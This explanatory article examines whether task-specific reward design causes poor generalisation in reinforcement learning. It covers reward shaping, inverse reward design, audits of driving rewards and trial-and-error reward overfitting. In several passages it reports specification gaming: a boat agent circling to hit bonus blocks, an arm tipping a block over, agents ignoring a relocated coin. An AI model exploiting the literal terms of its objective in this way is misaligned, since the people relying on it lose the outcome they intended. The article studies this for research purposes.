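# Does task-specific reward design cause poor generalisation in deep learning and reinforcement learning?

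## What the critique claims and how it can be tested

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as it can. In deep reinforcement learning, the program is a neural network. The method has produced programs that beat the best human players at Go, robots that walk and grasp, and language models that reason better than they could with only their initial training on text.

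Critics have long argued that these successes are narrow. An agent (the learning program) masters the task it practised but does badly when the task changes slightly. Critics blame the way people build such systems. Someone writes the reward by hand for one task, adjusts it until training works in one particular environment, and supervises the process closely. The complaint is still current. *Scalable Multi-Task Data Generation via Reinforcement Learning for Language-Conditioned Bimanual Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), a paper on two-handed robots, describes tuning a reward by hand for every task as tedious and as a severe limit on scaling to many tasks.

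That is a complaint about labour, though. A reward can cost somebody weeks of work and still produce an agent that copes well with new situations. Whether the reward *causes* poor generalisation is a separate question, and the usual form of the criticism runs four causal claims together:

- The designed reward limits generalisation, because a formula that suits one setting teaches behaviour that fails in others.
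- Narrow training environments limit it, because an agent that has met only one room or one game level has no reason to learn anything that holds beyond it.
- Tuning to a benchmark limits it, because researchers choose the settings that score best on a standard test, and those choices may not carry over.
- Human supervision limits it, because people who select the data and correct the agent keep it within what they thought of themselves.

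Any one of these could be true without the others, and each would need a different remedy. For example, if narrow environments cause the poor generalisation, designing better rewards would do little to fix it.

### Agents, rewards and values

If a wheeled robot must reach the door of a room, its control program is the agent and everything else is the environment. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Sutton and Barto's standard textbook, counts even the robot's motors as part of the environment, because the boundary lies where the agent's complete control ends. At each time step, the agent receives a state (here, the robot's position and sensor readings) and picks an action, such as rolling forward or turning. The environment then returns a new state and a reward, which is a single number. A policy is the rule that maps states to actions, or to probabilities of actions, and training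 changes this rule. An episode is one attempt, from the starting position until the robot arrives or runs out of time.

The agent maximises its return, meaning the reward it accumulates over time, and usually a discounted return:

G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

Here R₁ is the next reward, R₂ is the one after it, and γ, the discount rate, is a number between 0 and 1. Suppose the robot receives a reward of 1 for arriving at the door and 0 at every other step, with γ = 0.9. Arriving on the third step gives a return of 0.9² = 0.81, and arriving on the tenth gives about 0.39, so the faster route has the higher return. With γ = 1, both routes would give a return of 1. The textbook has an exercise about a maze robot that is trained with this undiscounted reward and doesn't get better at escaping, because a slow escape gives the same return as a fast one.

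A value function gives, for each state, the return the agent can expect if it starts there and follows a given policy. Under a policy that drives straight to the door, the position one step away has value 1, the position two steps away 0.9, and the next one 0.81. Each value equals the coming reward plus 0.9 times the value of the next position. This relation, the Bellman equation, lets an agent work out distant consequences from single steps of experience. Most algorithms estimate such values and shift the policy towards actions that lead to higher ones. But the estimates come from states the agent has visited, so the network has to extrapolate in a room it has never seen, and these definitions don't guarantee that it will extrapolate well.

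Most image classifiers are trained with supervised learning. The textbook's *Introduction* explains that, in this method, a supervisor labels each example with the correct answer, whereas a reinforcement learner has to discover good actions by trying them.

The robot's designer wants it to reach the door, so the task metric can be the percentage of episodes in which it does. The designed reward is the number the agent maximises, which may differ from the task metric. A reward of 1 on arrival is a sparse reward. It matches the task metric closely, but a robot that starts by moving at random may almost never receive it and so learn nothing. A dense reward, such as a small reward for every centimetre of progress towards the door, gives feedback at most steps. Adding such terms to guide learning is called reward shaping. Sutton and Barto advise against it. They argue that the reward should express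 "what you want achieved, not how you want it achieved", and that a chess program rewarded for taking pieces may learn to take pieces and lose the game.

### Three tests of generalisation

People use "generalisation" for several different abilities. Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, bring them into one framework by adding a context to the environment: a setting that stays fixed during an episode and determines everything about it except the available actions. Their example is a self-driving car. The context may change where the car starts, the light and weather in which it sees the road, the surface that governs how it handles, or the destination, which changes the reward. For the door robot this gives three tests, all without further training:

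- Unseen layouts of the same task: other rooms, with the door in other places.
- Changed appearance or rules: somebody repaints the door, or waxes the floor so that the wheels slip. (HackAtari, which runs trained game-playing agents on simplified variations of their games, is a test of this sort.)
- A new goal: the robot must now go to the window.

Testing a robot on a new goal is different from testing it in a new room. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, writes the policy as π(a | h, g), where a is the action, h the history of what the agent has observed and done, and g the task. A robot whose policy has no input g will drive to the door whatever it is asked to do. Its failure to visit the window shows that it had no way to receive the instruction, and is little evidence about the quality of its reward.

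The common measure of failure is the generalisation gap, which Kirk and colleagues define as performance in the training environments minus performance in the test environments. If the robot reaches the door in 95% of episodes in its training rooms and 60% in new rooms, the gap is 35 percentage points. A robot can have a small gap and still perform badly. A second robot that manages 50% in training rooms and 45% in new rooms has a gap of only 5 points but performs worse in both. A robot that moves at random might reach the door in 4% of episodes in either set of rooms, which gives a gap of zero. Kirk and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the gap only alongside test performance.

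Critics also point out that classic benchmarks cannot reveal a generalisation gap, because researchers traditionally train and test an agent on the same environment, such as an Atari game or a simulated robot in the physics engine MuJoCo. Procgen, a later set of games with computer-generated levels, separates training from testing. Its standard protocol is to train an agent on 200 fixed levels and test it on the full range.

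In drone racing, a small change to the track can make a trained agent fail. In *Bridging Performance and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning for Agile Flight* (2026), researchers took a policy trained on a single figure-of-eight track and added one gate directly on the path the drone already flew. The drone cleared the gate, then lost stability and crashed. A policy trained on another track turned the wrong way through the first gate of a new track because its training track had required that turn.

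### General algorithms and general agents

Claims of generality in this field take two forms. The weaker and much more common claim is that an algorithm is general, meaning that people can train it separately on many tasks with little adjustment. The stronger claim is that an agent is general, meaning that a single trained system performs well on tasks or environments it was not trained on.

In *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models*, Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2025) applied Dreamer, a general algorithm, to more than 150 tasks, from Atari games to simulated robots. With a single configuration, it matched or beat specialised methods. In Minecraft, it learned to collect diamonds from sparse rewards, without human data. These results are good evidence against the idea that every task needs its own hand-tuned learner, but they don't show that an agent trained on one of those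 tasks can do another. Hafner and colleagues leave a single model across domains to future work.

Gato came closer to a single system. In *A Generalist Agent*, Reed, Żołna and colleagues (2022) trained one network, with the same weights for every task, on 604 tasks that included playing Atari games, captioning images and stacking blocks with a real robot arm. However, competence on these tasks doesn't show that the network can generalise to tasks it wasn't trained on.

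SIMA 2, Google DeepMind's agent for three-dimensional video games, has been put to the harder test of playing games held out of training. *SIMA 2* (SIMA Team, 2025) reserves the word "general" for success in such games, and treats success at new tasks in familiar games as a sign of a more "performant" agent. In Minecraft, one of the held-out games, SIMA 2 completed tasks in 26 of 50 categories, while its predecessor completed tasks in two. So general agents exist, at least in part. But this result can't isolate the role of the reward, because SIMA 2 differs from a classic reinforcement learner in nearly every respect. It builds on Gemini, a large pretrained model, and most of its game data comes from recordings of human play.

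Generality can reduce performance. The drone researchers also trained a generalist that flies tracks it has never seen, and it was 14.52% slower than agents that each specialised in one track. A designer who needs only one track would reasonably choose the specialist.

Zhu's formal objective for a generalist agent is to maximise the expected sum of rewards r_g(s, a), averaged over environments e and tasks g. Each task still has its own reward, and the objective is general because it averages over tasks and environments. Under this definition, a general agent can be trained on task-specific rewards without contradiction, so the critique has to be an empirical claim about what happens in practice. Zhu still considers reward design an important engineering problem in its own right, since a robot's reward may have to combine success with time, energy and safety.

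### Earlier versions of the critique

The critique predates deep reinforcement learning, but its early form targeted task-specific representations and programs rather than rewards. *Autonomous Mental Development by Robots and Animals* (Weng, McClelland and colleagues, *Science*, January 2001) described how engineers traditionally built intelligent machines. They started with a task, designed a representation for it, then wrote and ran a program based on that representation. If such a machine learned at all, it learned from human-edited data and could do nothing beyond the representation its designer had chosen. *Developmental Robots*, from the same movement, discussed why robots built this way do badly in changing or unknown surroundings.

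Weng and colleagues proposed instead a robot that develops as a child does, through long interaction with the world, using a program whose author does not know the future tasks. They did not blame reward. Their prototype, SAIL, learned partly from a human minder who pressed a "good" or "bad" button, which is both reward and close supervision.

By 2018 the critique centred on the reward. Alex Irpan, who worked on robotics at Google Brain, collected the field's failures in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Doesn't Work Yet* (2018), an essay that people still quote. He complained of the method's "annoying tendency to overfit to your reward". In one of his examples, a robot arm was supposed to lift a red block and stack it on a blue one. The reward for lifting depended on the height of the red block's bottom face, so the policy learned to raise that face by tipping the block over.

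In the same essay, Irpan also blamed the environments. He and his co-workers had trained an agent to play a small mathematical game against a perfect opponent, and its performance dropped when it met an imperfect one. He thought training on a wide range of environments should in principle fix this, but doubted that the methods of 2018 could handle the variety. He also listed simplification among the conditions that help reinforcement learning succeed. OpenAI's Dota 2 bot, for example, played only the opening phase at that time, one against one, with a single character.

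Irpan describes a case of poor generalisation where no researcher had designed the reward, which is evidence against the reward explanation. He praises Atari as a benchmark because the game supplies the score, so researchers do not have to define a reward. Yet he reports that an agent trained on one Atari game does not generalise to others.

Andrey Kurenkov, then a graduate student at Stanford, offered a different explanation in *How to fix reinforcement learning*, a Gradient article also from 2018. He faulted the habit of training agents to learn every skill from scratch with little more than a low-level reward signal, and proposed giving the agent its goal as an input. Systems such as SIMA 2 have since made parts of these earlier critiques outdated, but Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, restated the argument in 2025 for language models trained by reinforcement learning on narrow tasks.

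### What would count as evidence

Suppose the door robot trains in one room, with a reward for getting closer to the door, and then fails in a second room where a wall stands in the way. The reward may be at fault, because it favours pressing against the wall at the point nearest the door. Or the robot may have memorised a route through the first room and would have failed under any reward. Its builders may also have picked a learning rate that happened to suit the first room, or steered the training away from situations like this one. Any of these four explanations could account for the failure, and we can't tell which is right from a robot trained with one reward in one room. Most anecdotes in this debate have the same limitation.

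Experiments can separate these possible causes by changing one at a time. To test the reward, researchers keep the rooms, the algorithm and the amount of training fixed, train one robot on the distance reward and another on the arrival reward, and compare the two in unseen rooms. To test the environments, they keep the reward fixed and train one robot in a single room and another in five hundred. Tuning and supervision need the same kind of test.

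Experiments with the game CoinRun illustrate the second design. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), agents rewarded for reaching a coin learned to run to the end of the level, where the coin had always been during training, and usually ignored the coin when it was elsewhere. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a replication in which the coin's position varied within the last fifth of each training level, and the resulting agent could find coins anywhere in the level. Both experiments rewarded reaching the coin, so the reward cannot explain the difference.

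Experiments on the reward are harder to get right. The two robots maximise different rewards, so their returns are not comparable and they can only be compared on the task metric. A robot trained on the sparse arrival reward may also fail to learn at all, in which case its generalisation gap will be near zero because it performs badly in both training and testing. The reward also affects what the agent experiences. Even in an identical room, a robot rewarded for approaching the door spends its time in different places from one that is still wandering. Part of any effect of the reward may therefore come from the range of situations the agent meets.

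Training results also depend on chance. Irpan trained an agent ten times to balance a pendulum, one of the simplest control problems in use, with the same reward and settings, changing only the random seed. Three runs failed. A comparison of two rewards with one run each could easily make either one look better.

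## How a hand-written reward becomes wrong outside its original setting

A designed reward can contain a mistake that has no effect in the layout where the designer tests it. The agent behaves as intended there, so the designer keeps the reward, but in another layout the same reward makes an unintended behaviour optimal. Better learning doesn't help, because an agent that maximises the reward perfectly will do the wrong thing.

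Suppose a robot receives a reward of 10 for reaching a goal, which ends the episode. To give it earlier feedback, the designer adds a checkpoint just off the path. The robot can collect 1.5 there on its next step, then move off and back on to collect another 1.5 every second step indefinitely. The discount rate γ is 0.9.

When the goal is two steps away, going straight there gives a return of 0.9 × 10 = 9. Circling the checkpoint forever gives

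1.5 + 0.9² × 1.5 + 0.9⁴ × 1.5 + … = 1.5 / (1 − 0.81) ≈ 7.89

so the robot goes to the goal. Visiting the checkpoint once and then going to the goal is also worse, at 1.5 + 0.81 × 9 = 8.79. The designer sees a robot that reaches the goal every time and concludes that the reward works. Then somebody moves the goal further away.

| Steps to the goal | Return for going there | Return for circling | Best policy |
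|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9.00 | 7.89 | Go to the goal |
| 3 | 8.10 | 7.89 | Go to the goal |
| 4 | 7.29 | 7.89 | Circle |
| 5 | 6.56 | 7.89 | Circle |

The checkpoint is worth the same in every row, but discounting makes the goal worth less with each extra step. When the goal is four steps away, the best policy switches from reaching the goal to circling the checkpoint, and a perfect learner's success rate drops from 100% to zero. A weak learner that never found the checkpoint would do better on the task metric. Raising the goal's reward to 15 would only delay the switch until the goal was eight steps away.

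Researchers call this specification gaming. In *Specification gaming*, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) define it as behaviour that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome", and they had collected around 60 examples. In one that closely resembles the checkpoint problem, an agent playing the boat-racing game Coast Runners received extra reward for hitting green blocks along the track. It learned to go in circles hitting the same blocks instead of finishing the race. They also warn that a stronger algorithm can worsen the problem, since it may find an intricate exploit that a weaker one would miss.

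The boat failed in the game it trained on, so its designers could see the problem. The checkpoint robot's problem is harder to notice because nothing looks wrong in its first layout.

### A bonus that cannot change the best policy

In 1999 Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved that one form of bonus is safe in every layout. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which might be higher for states nearer the goal. When the agent moves from s to s′, it receives its ordinary task reward plus

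F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Moving to a state of higher potential generally earns a bonus, and moving back costs the agent what it gained. To see why this is safe, add up the discounted bonuses over an episode. For three steps, the sum is

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] = γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀)

The sum telescopes because every intermediate potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. An episode of T steps leaves γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀), or just −Φ(s₀) if the final state has potential zero. The agent's actions don't affect where it started, so every policy's return from that state shifts by the same amount. The best policy therefore stays best, and a nearly optimal policy stays nearly optimal. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) sets out the original proof step by step, which reaches the same result by subtracting Φ(s) from both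 sides of the Bellman equation.

We can repair the checkpoint with this formula by giving it a potential of 1.67 and every other state a potential of zero. Stepping onto the checkpoint still earns 0.9 × 1.67 = 1.5, but stepping off now subtracts 1.67 from the reward. The discounted value of one loop is 1.5 − 0.9 × 1.67 = 0, so the robot gains nothing by circling and goes to the goal from any distance.

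Klassen also recalls a bicycle-riding agent from 1998 whose designers rewarded it for riding towards the goal but didn't punish it for riding away. It rode in circles of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point.

The theorem holds only if the bonus uses the same γ as the return. If episodes never end, γ must also be below 1 and the potentials bounded, so that the last term shrinks to zero. With γ = 1, every policy must eventually reach a final state. The potential of the final state matters too. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) shows this with a counterexample in which an agent chooses between two final states, the first with a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, the second with a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. With shaping, the agent receives 1,000γ for reaching the first and 100 + 10γ for reaching the second, so it prefers the first for any γ above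 about 0.1, even though the original reward there is 0. Setting the potential to zero wherever an episode stops removes the problem.

The designer must also keep the task reward and add the bonus to it. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, stresses that the guarantee does not cover methods that replace the task reward with a learned or generated one, unless someone proves a separate link between the two rewards.

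Ng, Harada and Russell also proved a converse. As *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* (Khabibullaev and Dandekar, 2026) explains, only a potential-based bonus is sure to preserve the best policy when the designer knows nothing further about the environment's dynamics or rewards. A designer who knows that the goal will always be two steps away can use the original checkpoint, but one who wants the reward to generalise to unknown layouts needs a potential-based bonus to be sure of keeping the best policy.

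### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem's guarantee covers only the optimal policy, and a trained network may be far from optimal. In a room the agent has never visited, the best policy is the same with or without shaping, but the theorem is no evidence that the network has found it. The theorem also doesn't limit how long learning takes. *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026) notes that a bad potential can slow learning arbitrarily, for instance by steering exploration away from useful parts of the environment.

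Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* helps to explain why. It proves that, for several standard algorithms, adding a potential-based bonus leads to the same updates as taking the learner's initial value estimates from the potential. The potential is therefore a first guess about which states are good. Experience corrects the guess in states the agent visits, but a good guess for one layout may be a poor one for another. For example, the 1999 experiments used the distance to the goal in grids without walls, where it equals the length of the shortest path. If a wall is in the way, the same potential leads the agent up against it.

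Khabibullaev and Dandekar measured how much this matters. They trained agents with PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, on small grids crossed by a wall or a line of lava with a single opening. Each episode had a new map, and they tested the agents on held-out maps using only the task reward. They ran each condition ten times, changing only the bonus between conditions.

One potential measured the shortest path around obstacles. On the lava maps, when agents could see a 5 × 5 area, it raised final success from 71% with the sparse reward to 89%. On the wall maps, with the same view, success was 96% with the sparse reward but 68% with the potential, because three of the ten shaped runs got stuck in loops and never learned. With so few runs, the difference on the wall maps may be due to chance, although all ten sparse-reward runs learned. Khabibullaev and Dandekar tried shifting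 the potential, but this didn't fix the loops, and they don't know what causes them.

Another bonus rewarded progress towards the goal but did not penalise moving back, the same mistake as in the bicycle example. The agent did not learn the task in any of the 20 runs with this bonus. The form of the bonus therefore matters a great deal, though the safe form does not guarantee a good agent.

A reward can make agents less safe during training even if the best policy is safe. A potential based on straight-line distance was negative everywhere except at final states, where it had to be zero, and lava counts as a final state. Halfway to the goal, a step into lava therefore earned a bonus of about 0.5, while the best step towards the goal earned about 0.12. Over a whole episode, the bonuses add up to the same total whether the agent dies or succeeds, so they give no advantage to dying, but agents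 early in training hadn't learned that yet. With the 5 × 5 view, 58% of episodes in the first 500,000 steps ended in lava, compared with 19% under the sparse reward.

### Treating the written reward as evidence

Potential-based shaping prevents a bad bonus from distorting a sound task reward, but it can't fix a task reward that leaves something out. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) proposed a way for a robot to allow for such omissions. In their example, an engineer expects her robot to encounter grass and dirt paths. She writes a reward for reaching a target quickly while staying off the grass, and it works in her tests. She never thinks about lava, so the reward doesn't assign it a sensible value, and a robot that follows the reward literally may drive into the lava.

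Their idea is that the robot should treat Alice's formula as evidence about what she wants, and should remember where she tested it. They write the reward of a trajectory ξ (a sequence of states and actions) as wᵀφ(ξ). Here φ(ξ) lists the trajectory's features, such as the number of steps on grass, and w holds the weight of each feature. Call the weights Alice wrote w̃, the weights she really intended w\*, and her training environment M̃. The probability that she would write w̃ is then

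P(w̃ | w\*, M̃) ∝ exp( β · E[ w\*ᵀφ(ξ) | ξ ~ π(ξ | w̃, M̃) ] )

To evaluate how likely Alice is to write a given reward formula, we let the robot act on that formula in the training environment and score its behaviour by the intended reward. The higher the expected score, the more likely she is to write the formula. The parameter β measures how good she is at designing rewards. With β = 0 she writes formulas at random, and with a large β she almost always picks one that works well in training.

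Bayes' rule then gives each possible intended reward w\* a probability proportional to P(w̃ | w\*, M̃) × P(w\*), where P(w\*) is the robot's prior probability for w\*. Suppose one candidate for w\* rewards grass. Alice's formula made the robot avoid grass, which scores badly under that candidate, so that candidate becomes less probable. Suppose two other candidates differ only in the weight they put on lava, −10 in one and +10 in the other. There was no lava in training, so both give the training behaviour the same score, and the evidence can't favour one over the other. The robot therefore ends up unsure about lava, though it is fairly sure about grass.

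The exact calculation takes a lot of computation, because it requires finding the robot's best behaviour under every formula Alice might have written. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues approximated it by sampling a limited number of formulas or by treating the robot's training behaviour as if an expert had demonstrated it.

Knowing that it is unsure doesn't yet make the robot careful. Say three samples from its beliefs give lava weights of +5, 0 and −5, the short route crosses one square of lava, and a detour costs 2. The average weight is 0, so a robot that plans with the average drives through the lava and saves 2. Risk-averse planning instead picks the trajectory with the best worst case:

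ξ\* = argmax over ξ of min over i of wᵢᵀφ(ξ)

The worst case is −5 for the lava route and −2 for the detour, so the robot takes the detour. In practice, taking the worst case separately at each step worked better than taking it once for the whole route, probably because a small set of samples seldom includes one that gives every kind of terrain a low reward.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested inverse reward design on a grid called Lavaland. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test maps were 5% lava. The researchers counted how often the robot entered a lava square. In the simple versions, where the robot had a sensor feature for each terrain, a robot using inverse reward design reliably avoided lava, but one that took the written reward literally did not.

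In a harder version, the robot received only sensor readings of 50 numbers each, with no feature for lava. The written reward was +1 for the target, +0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass. The method still helped when this reward was fitted to the raw readings. All methods did worse when the reward depended on a classifier that sorted each square into dirt, grass or target, because the classifier could mistake lava for the target.

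Another test reproduced specification gaming. Two sets of sensors gave matching readings of the terrain in training, but on the test maps some squares registered as the target on one set and as grass on the other. A robot that took its reward literally could head for these false targets, while the cautious robot went to a target that registered on both sets.

The robots in Lavaland plan a new route on every map, so a failure there can't come from a network that memorised its training maps. Lavaland is therefore unusually clear evidence that a written reward alone can cause failure in a new setting. It doesn't show how often real designers leave out something like lava, because the experimenters chose the omission. The remedy also has drawbacks. A robot that avoids everything unfamiliar would avoid an unexpected pot of gold too, as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues admit, and the method can recover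 the intended reward only if it was among the possibilities the robot was given.

### One reward per environment

Real designers appear in Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018), in *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*. Designers usually look for one reward that works in all their training environments, and a change that fixes the behaviour in one often breaks it in another. Ratner and colleagues let people write a separate reward for each environment and then combined them. If θ̃ᵢ is the reward somebody wrote for environment M̃ᵢ, and θ is a candidate for the true reward, then

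P(θ | θ̃₁, …, θ̃_N) ∝ P(θ) × P(θ̃₁ | θ, M̃₁) × … × P(θ̃_N | θ, M̃_N)

Each factor is the same kind of likelihood as in inverse reward design, so a candidate reward function keeps a high probability only if it gives high reward to the behaviour in all the environments. The robot then plans with the average of this distribution.

The researchers recruited 30 people to set rewards for grid worlds and 60 to set them for a simulated robot arm, which had to move around a table, a vase and a person. Participants adjusted sliders until the robot followed a route they had been shown. On average, setting separate rewards took 51.4% less time. It also reduced regret, the true reward lost compared with the best possible route, by 69.8% in environments not used to design the rewards.

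Some of this gain could have come from the method's statistical inference, which treats written rewards as evidence in a way that ordinary reward design does not. Ratner and colleagues therefore applied the same inference to the single rewards that people had written for all environments together, and found that rewards written separately for each environment still did better.

Separate design helped most when each environment contained three or four of the five terrain types, and did about as well as joint design when each contained two or all five. Regret was also lower when few different rewards could produce the desired route in a training environment. Such environments are harder to design for, but they constrain the reward more tightly. A narrow or uninformative set of environments can therefore lead to a worse *reward*, as well as a network with too little experience, so two of the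 causes in the critique are partly linked.

Participants had an easier task than most reward designers, because they could see the right answer and only had to find weights that reproduced it. The study is still good evidence that the way people write a reward affects how well it generalises to new environments.

### Rewards in published driving research

In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) examined the rewards in 19 papers on reinforcement learning for self-driving cars, most from leading conferences and journals, and judged that at least 13 used reward shaping. Some rewarded the car for staying near the centre of its lane, and one penalised it for changing lanes. These are sensible habits on most roads, but a penalty for changing lanes discourages a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably.

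Knox and colleagues studied ten of the papers in detail. Eight used reward shaping, and none of those eight separated the shaping from the true objective or discussed whether it left the best policy unchanged.

Knox and colleagues then compared the return for a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with the return for a car that stays parked. They could estimate both returns for nine of the ten papers, in most cases only after asking the authors for details that the papers left out. In seven of those nine papers, the reward function gave the crash a higher return than staying parked.

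For a stricter test, they asked how often a car could crash before its reward favoured staying parked. If p is the chance of completing the trip, the two options are equal when

G(parked) = p × G(success) + (1 − p) × G(crash)

Take a made-up reward that pays 10 for success, 0 for staying parked and −5 for a crash. The equation gives p = 1/3, or one completed trip for every two crashes. If the trip is 10 kilometres long and crashes happen halfway, the reward accepts one collision every 10 kilometres. None of the nine published rewards demanded safer driving than Knox and colleagues' rough estimate for a drunk 16- or 17-year-old in the United States. The most cautious of them would have approved a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as that. (One of the nine papers presented its task as a racing game, so real-world safety is the wrong standard for it.)

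One defence of these rewards is that a heavy penalty for crashing can teach an unskilled driving agent never to move. Knox and colleagues accept that this can happen, but suggest starting from a better policy, or raising the penalty gradually as the agent improves, without weakening the true objective.

The audit shows that flawed rewards were common, but it can't show how much harm they did, because Knox and colleagues calculated returns on paper and did not retrain the cars with better rewards. They found no blatantly catastrophic exploits in the published results, and think this may be because designers worked by trial and error, adjusting the reward when they noticed such behaviour until it stopped. The rewards in all eight papers whose authors described their process were designed this way. Knox and colleagues suspected that trial and error fits a reward to the context in which it is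 tested and leaves its effects elsewhere unknown. Booth and colleagues later examined this worry with expert designers.

Later reviews suggest that driving researchers have not solved the problem. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that driving depends on the region, the weather and the type of road, so a single fixed formula is unlikely to suit all conditions. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) found that researchers still widely relied on sparse or poorly shaped rewards. It also found experiments that compared only a few handcrafted variants.

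A simpler reward may carry over better to new settings. *CaRL* (2025) replaced a complicated sum of driving bonuses with one main term, the share of the route completed, and punished infractions by reducing that term or ending the episode. In the driving simulator CARLA, this method clearly outperformed reinforcement learning methods with more complex rewards. With minimal changes, it was also the best learning-based approach on nuPlan, another driving benchmark. However, *CaRL* trained separately for each benchmark, so the results are evidence that the method is general but little evidence about whether one trained driver would perform well in both. The fault the paper found in a popular complex reward also concerned training rather than generalisation, since PPO failed to optimise that reward with larger batches of data.

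### A wrong reward or a policy that fails to generalise

When an agent misbehaves in a new setting, the designer can check whether the reward is causing the problem. Knox and colleagues propose taking the trajectory the agent followed, changing it just enough to remove the bad behaviour, and comparing the returns of the two trajectories under the designed reward. If the original trajectory scores higher, the reward encourages the bad behaviour.

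The checkpoint robot fails this check. With the goal five steps away, circling returns 7.89 and going to the goal returns 6.56, so the specification is wrong. Suppose instead that a robot trained with the goal two steps away has learned to move two squares to the right and stop. When the goal is five steps away, it still stops after two squares and its return is zero. The designed reward ranks going to the goal above this behaviour, so the fault is in what the robot learned. The CoinRun agents that ran past the coin failed in the same way, since collecting the coin would have earned them more. Researchers call this failure goal misgeneralisation.

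Krakovna and colleagues include the choice of training environment in "task specification", so by their definition CoinRun's designers also misspecified the task. A narrower definition that covers only the reward is more useful for a question about rewards, because CoinRun could be fixed without changing the reward formula.

The two failures can also hide each other. A robot tested without further training acts on what it has already learned and doesn't use the reward formula. If it was trained with the goal two steps away, it may simply have learned to head for the goal. Placed five steps away, it would go there and receive a reward of 6.56, although 7.89 was available. It would succeed at the task because it failed to maximise its reward, and nobody would notice the mistake in the formula until they trained the robot further in the new layout or had it plan a route using the formula.

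## Rewards tuned by trial and error to one algorithm

The checkpoint bonus and the Lavaland reward made the wrong behaviour optimal in a new layout, so even a perfect learner would have failed with them. A reward can also be fitted too closely to one learner. Designers usually judge a draft reward by training an agent with it, so the reward they end up with suits the algorithm and settings they happened to use. An agent trained with another algorithm may learn almost nothing from the same reward, even in the same environment.

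### The best reward depends on the learner

Sutton and Barto advise designers to reward only what they want achieved. Barto also co-wrote a paper in which that advice turns out badly for a learner with limited time. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, separated the designed reward from the task metric, which they called fitness. They then defined the optimal reward for a given agent as

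r\* = argmax over r of E[F(h)]

Here h is the agent's whole history as it learns with reward r in an environment drawn at random from some range, and F(h) is the agent's score on the task metric. Finding r\* is called the optimal reward problem. The solution depends on the agent. Singh, Lewis and colleagues count the learning algorithm and all its parameters as part of the agent (*Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, 2010), so a reward that is optimal for one algorithm may be a poor choice for another.

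The 2009 paper illustrates this with a 6 × 6 grid called Hungry-Thirsty, which has food in one corner and water in another. Each time the agent eats, it is fed for one step, which adds one to the task metric. The agent can't eat while it is thirsty, and after a drink it becomes thirsty again with probability 0.1 at each step. Water therefore matters only because it lets the agent eat. Singh and colleagues tried 3,240 rewards on agents that each learned for 75,000 steps.

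Agents rewarded only for being fed did very poorly. The best reward function also gave 0.04 less for being hungry and thirsty than for being hungry alone, so the agent had a reason to drink before it had learned that drinking leads to food. The size of this penalty mattered a great deal, because when the reward for avoiding thirst was too large, agents drank so often that they seldom ate.

The food and water were in different corners for different agents, so the best reward couldn't depend on the location of either. It included only the fact that thirst gets in the way of eating, which was true in every layout, and each agent learned the route for itself. A reward can therefore be tailored to a task and a learner without being tailored to one layout.

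Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010) provide the clearest evidence that the best reward depends on the learner. In *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, they varied how many steps ahead an agent planned, from 0 to 9, and kept the environment the same. The agent hunted for worms in a small grid with three dead-end corridors. For each planning depth, they searched for the best mix of two rewards, one for eating a worm and one for taking an action the agent had not taken recently in the same situation.

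An agent that planned eight or more steps ahead could always find a route to the worm, so a reward for worms alone was already optimal for it. An agent that planned no steps ahead moved at random under any reward. At the planning depths in between, the second reward helped a lot, because it made the agent search the corridors systematically when the worm was out of range. At some depths, it helped at least as much as planning two more steps ahead.

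In another experiment, the agent could plan any number of steps ahead but could see the worm only when standing on it. When rewarded only for eating worms, it ate about one every 116,000 steps, far fewer than an agent moving at random, which ate one every 167. With the best mix of rewards, it ate one every 13 steps. An agent that remembered where it had already looked ate one every 9.

Sorg and colleagues conjecture that a tailored reward helps less when the learner has fewer limitations. On this view, tailoring the reward compensates for those limitations, and the designer may have to do it again whenever the learner changes.

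### Ranking thousands of rewards

In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), Booth, Knox and colleagues surveyed 24 practitioners and found that 92% had used trial and error to design their most recent reward. They then asked whether this process can overfit a reward, much as a classifier can overfit its training images.

Their definition uses the idea of a learning context, which is an algorithm, its settings and an environment. Let M be the task metric, D₁ the contexts in which the designer tested the reward, and D the wider range of contexts in which someone might use it. A reward r₁ is overfit to D₁ if there is an alternative r₂ for which

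E[M | r₁, D₁] > E[M | r₂, D₁]

E[M | r₁, D] < E[M | r₂, D]

Suppose agents trained with reward A score 90 with PPO and 20 with a second algorithm, while agents trained with reward B score 80 and 70. A designer who tests only with PPO will choose A, although A averages 55 across both algorithms and B averages 75. Reward A is overfit to PPO. This can happen even if both rewards describe the task well and have the same best policy.

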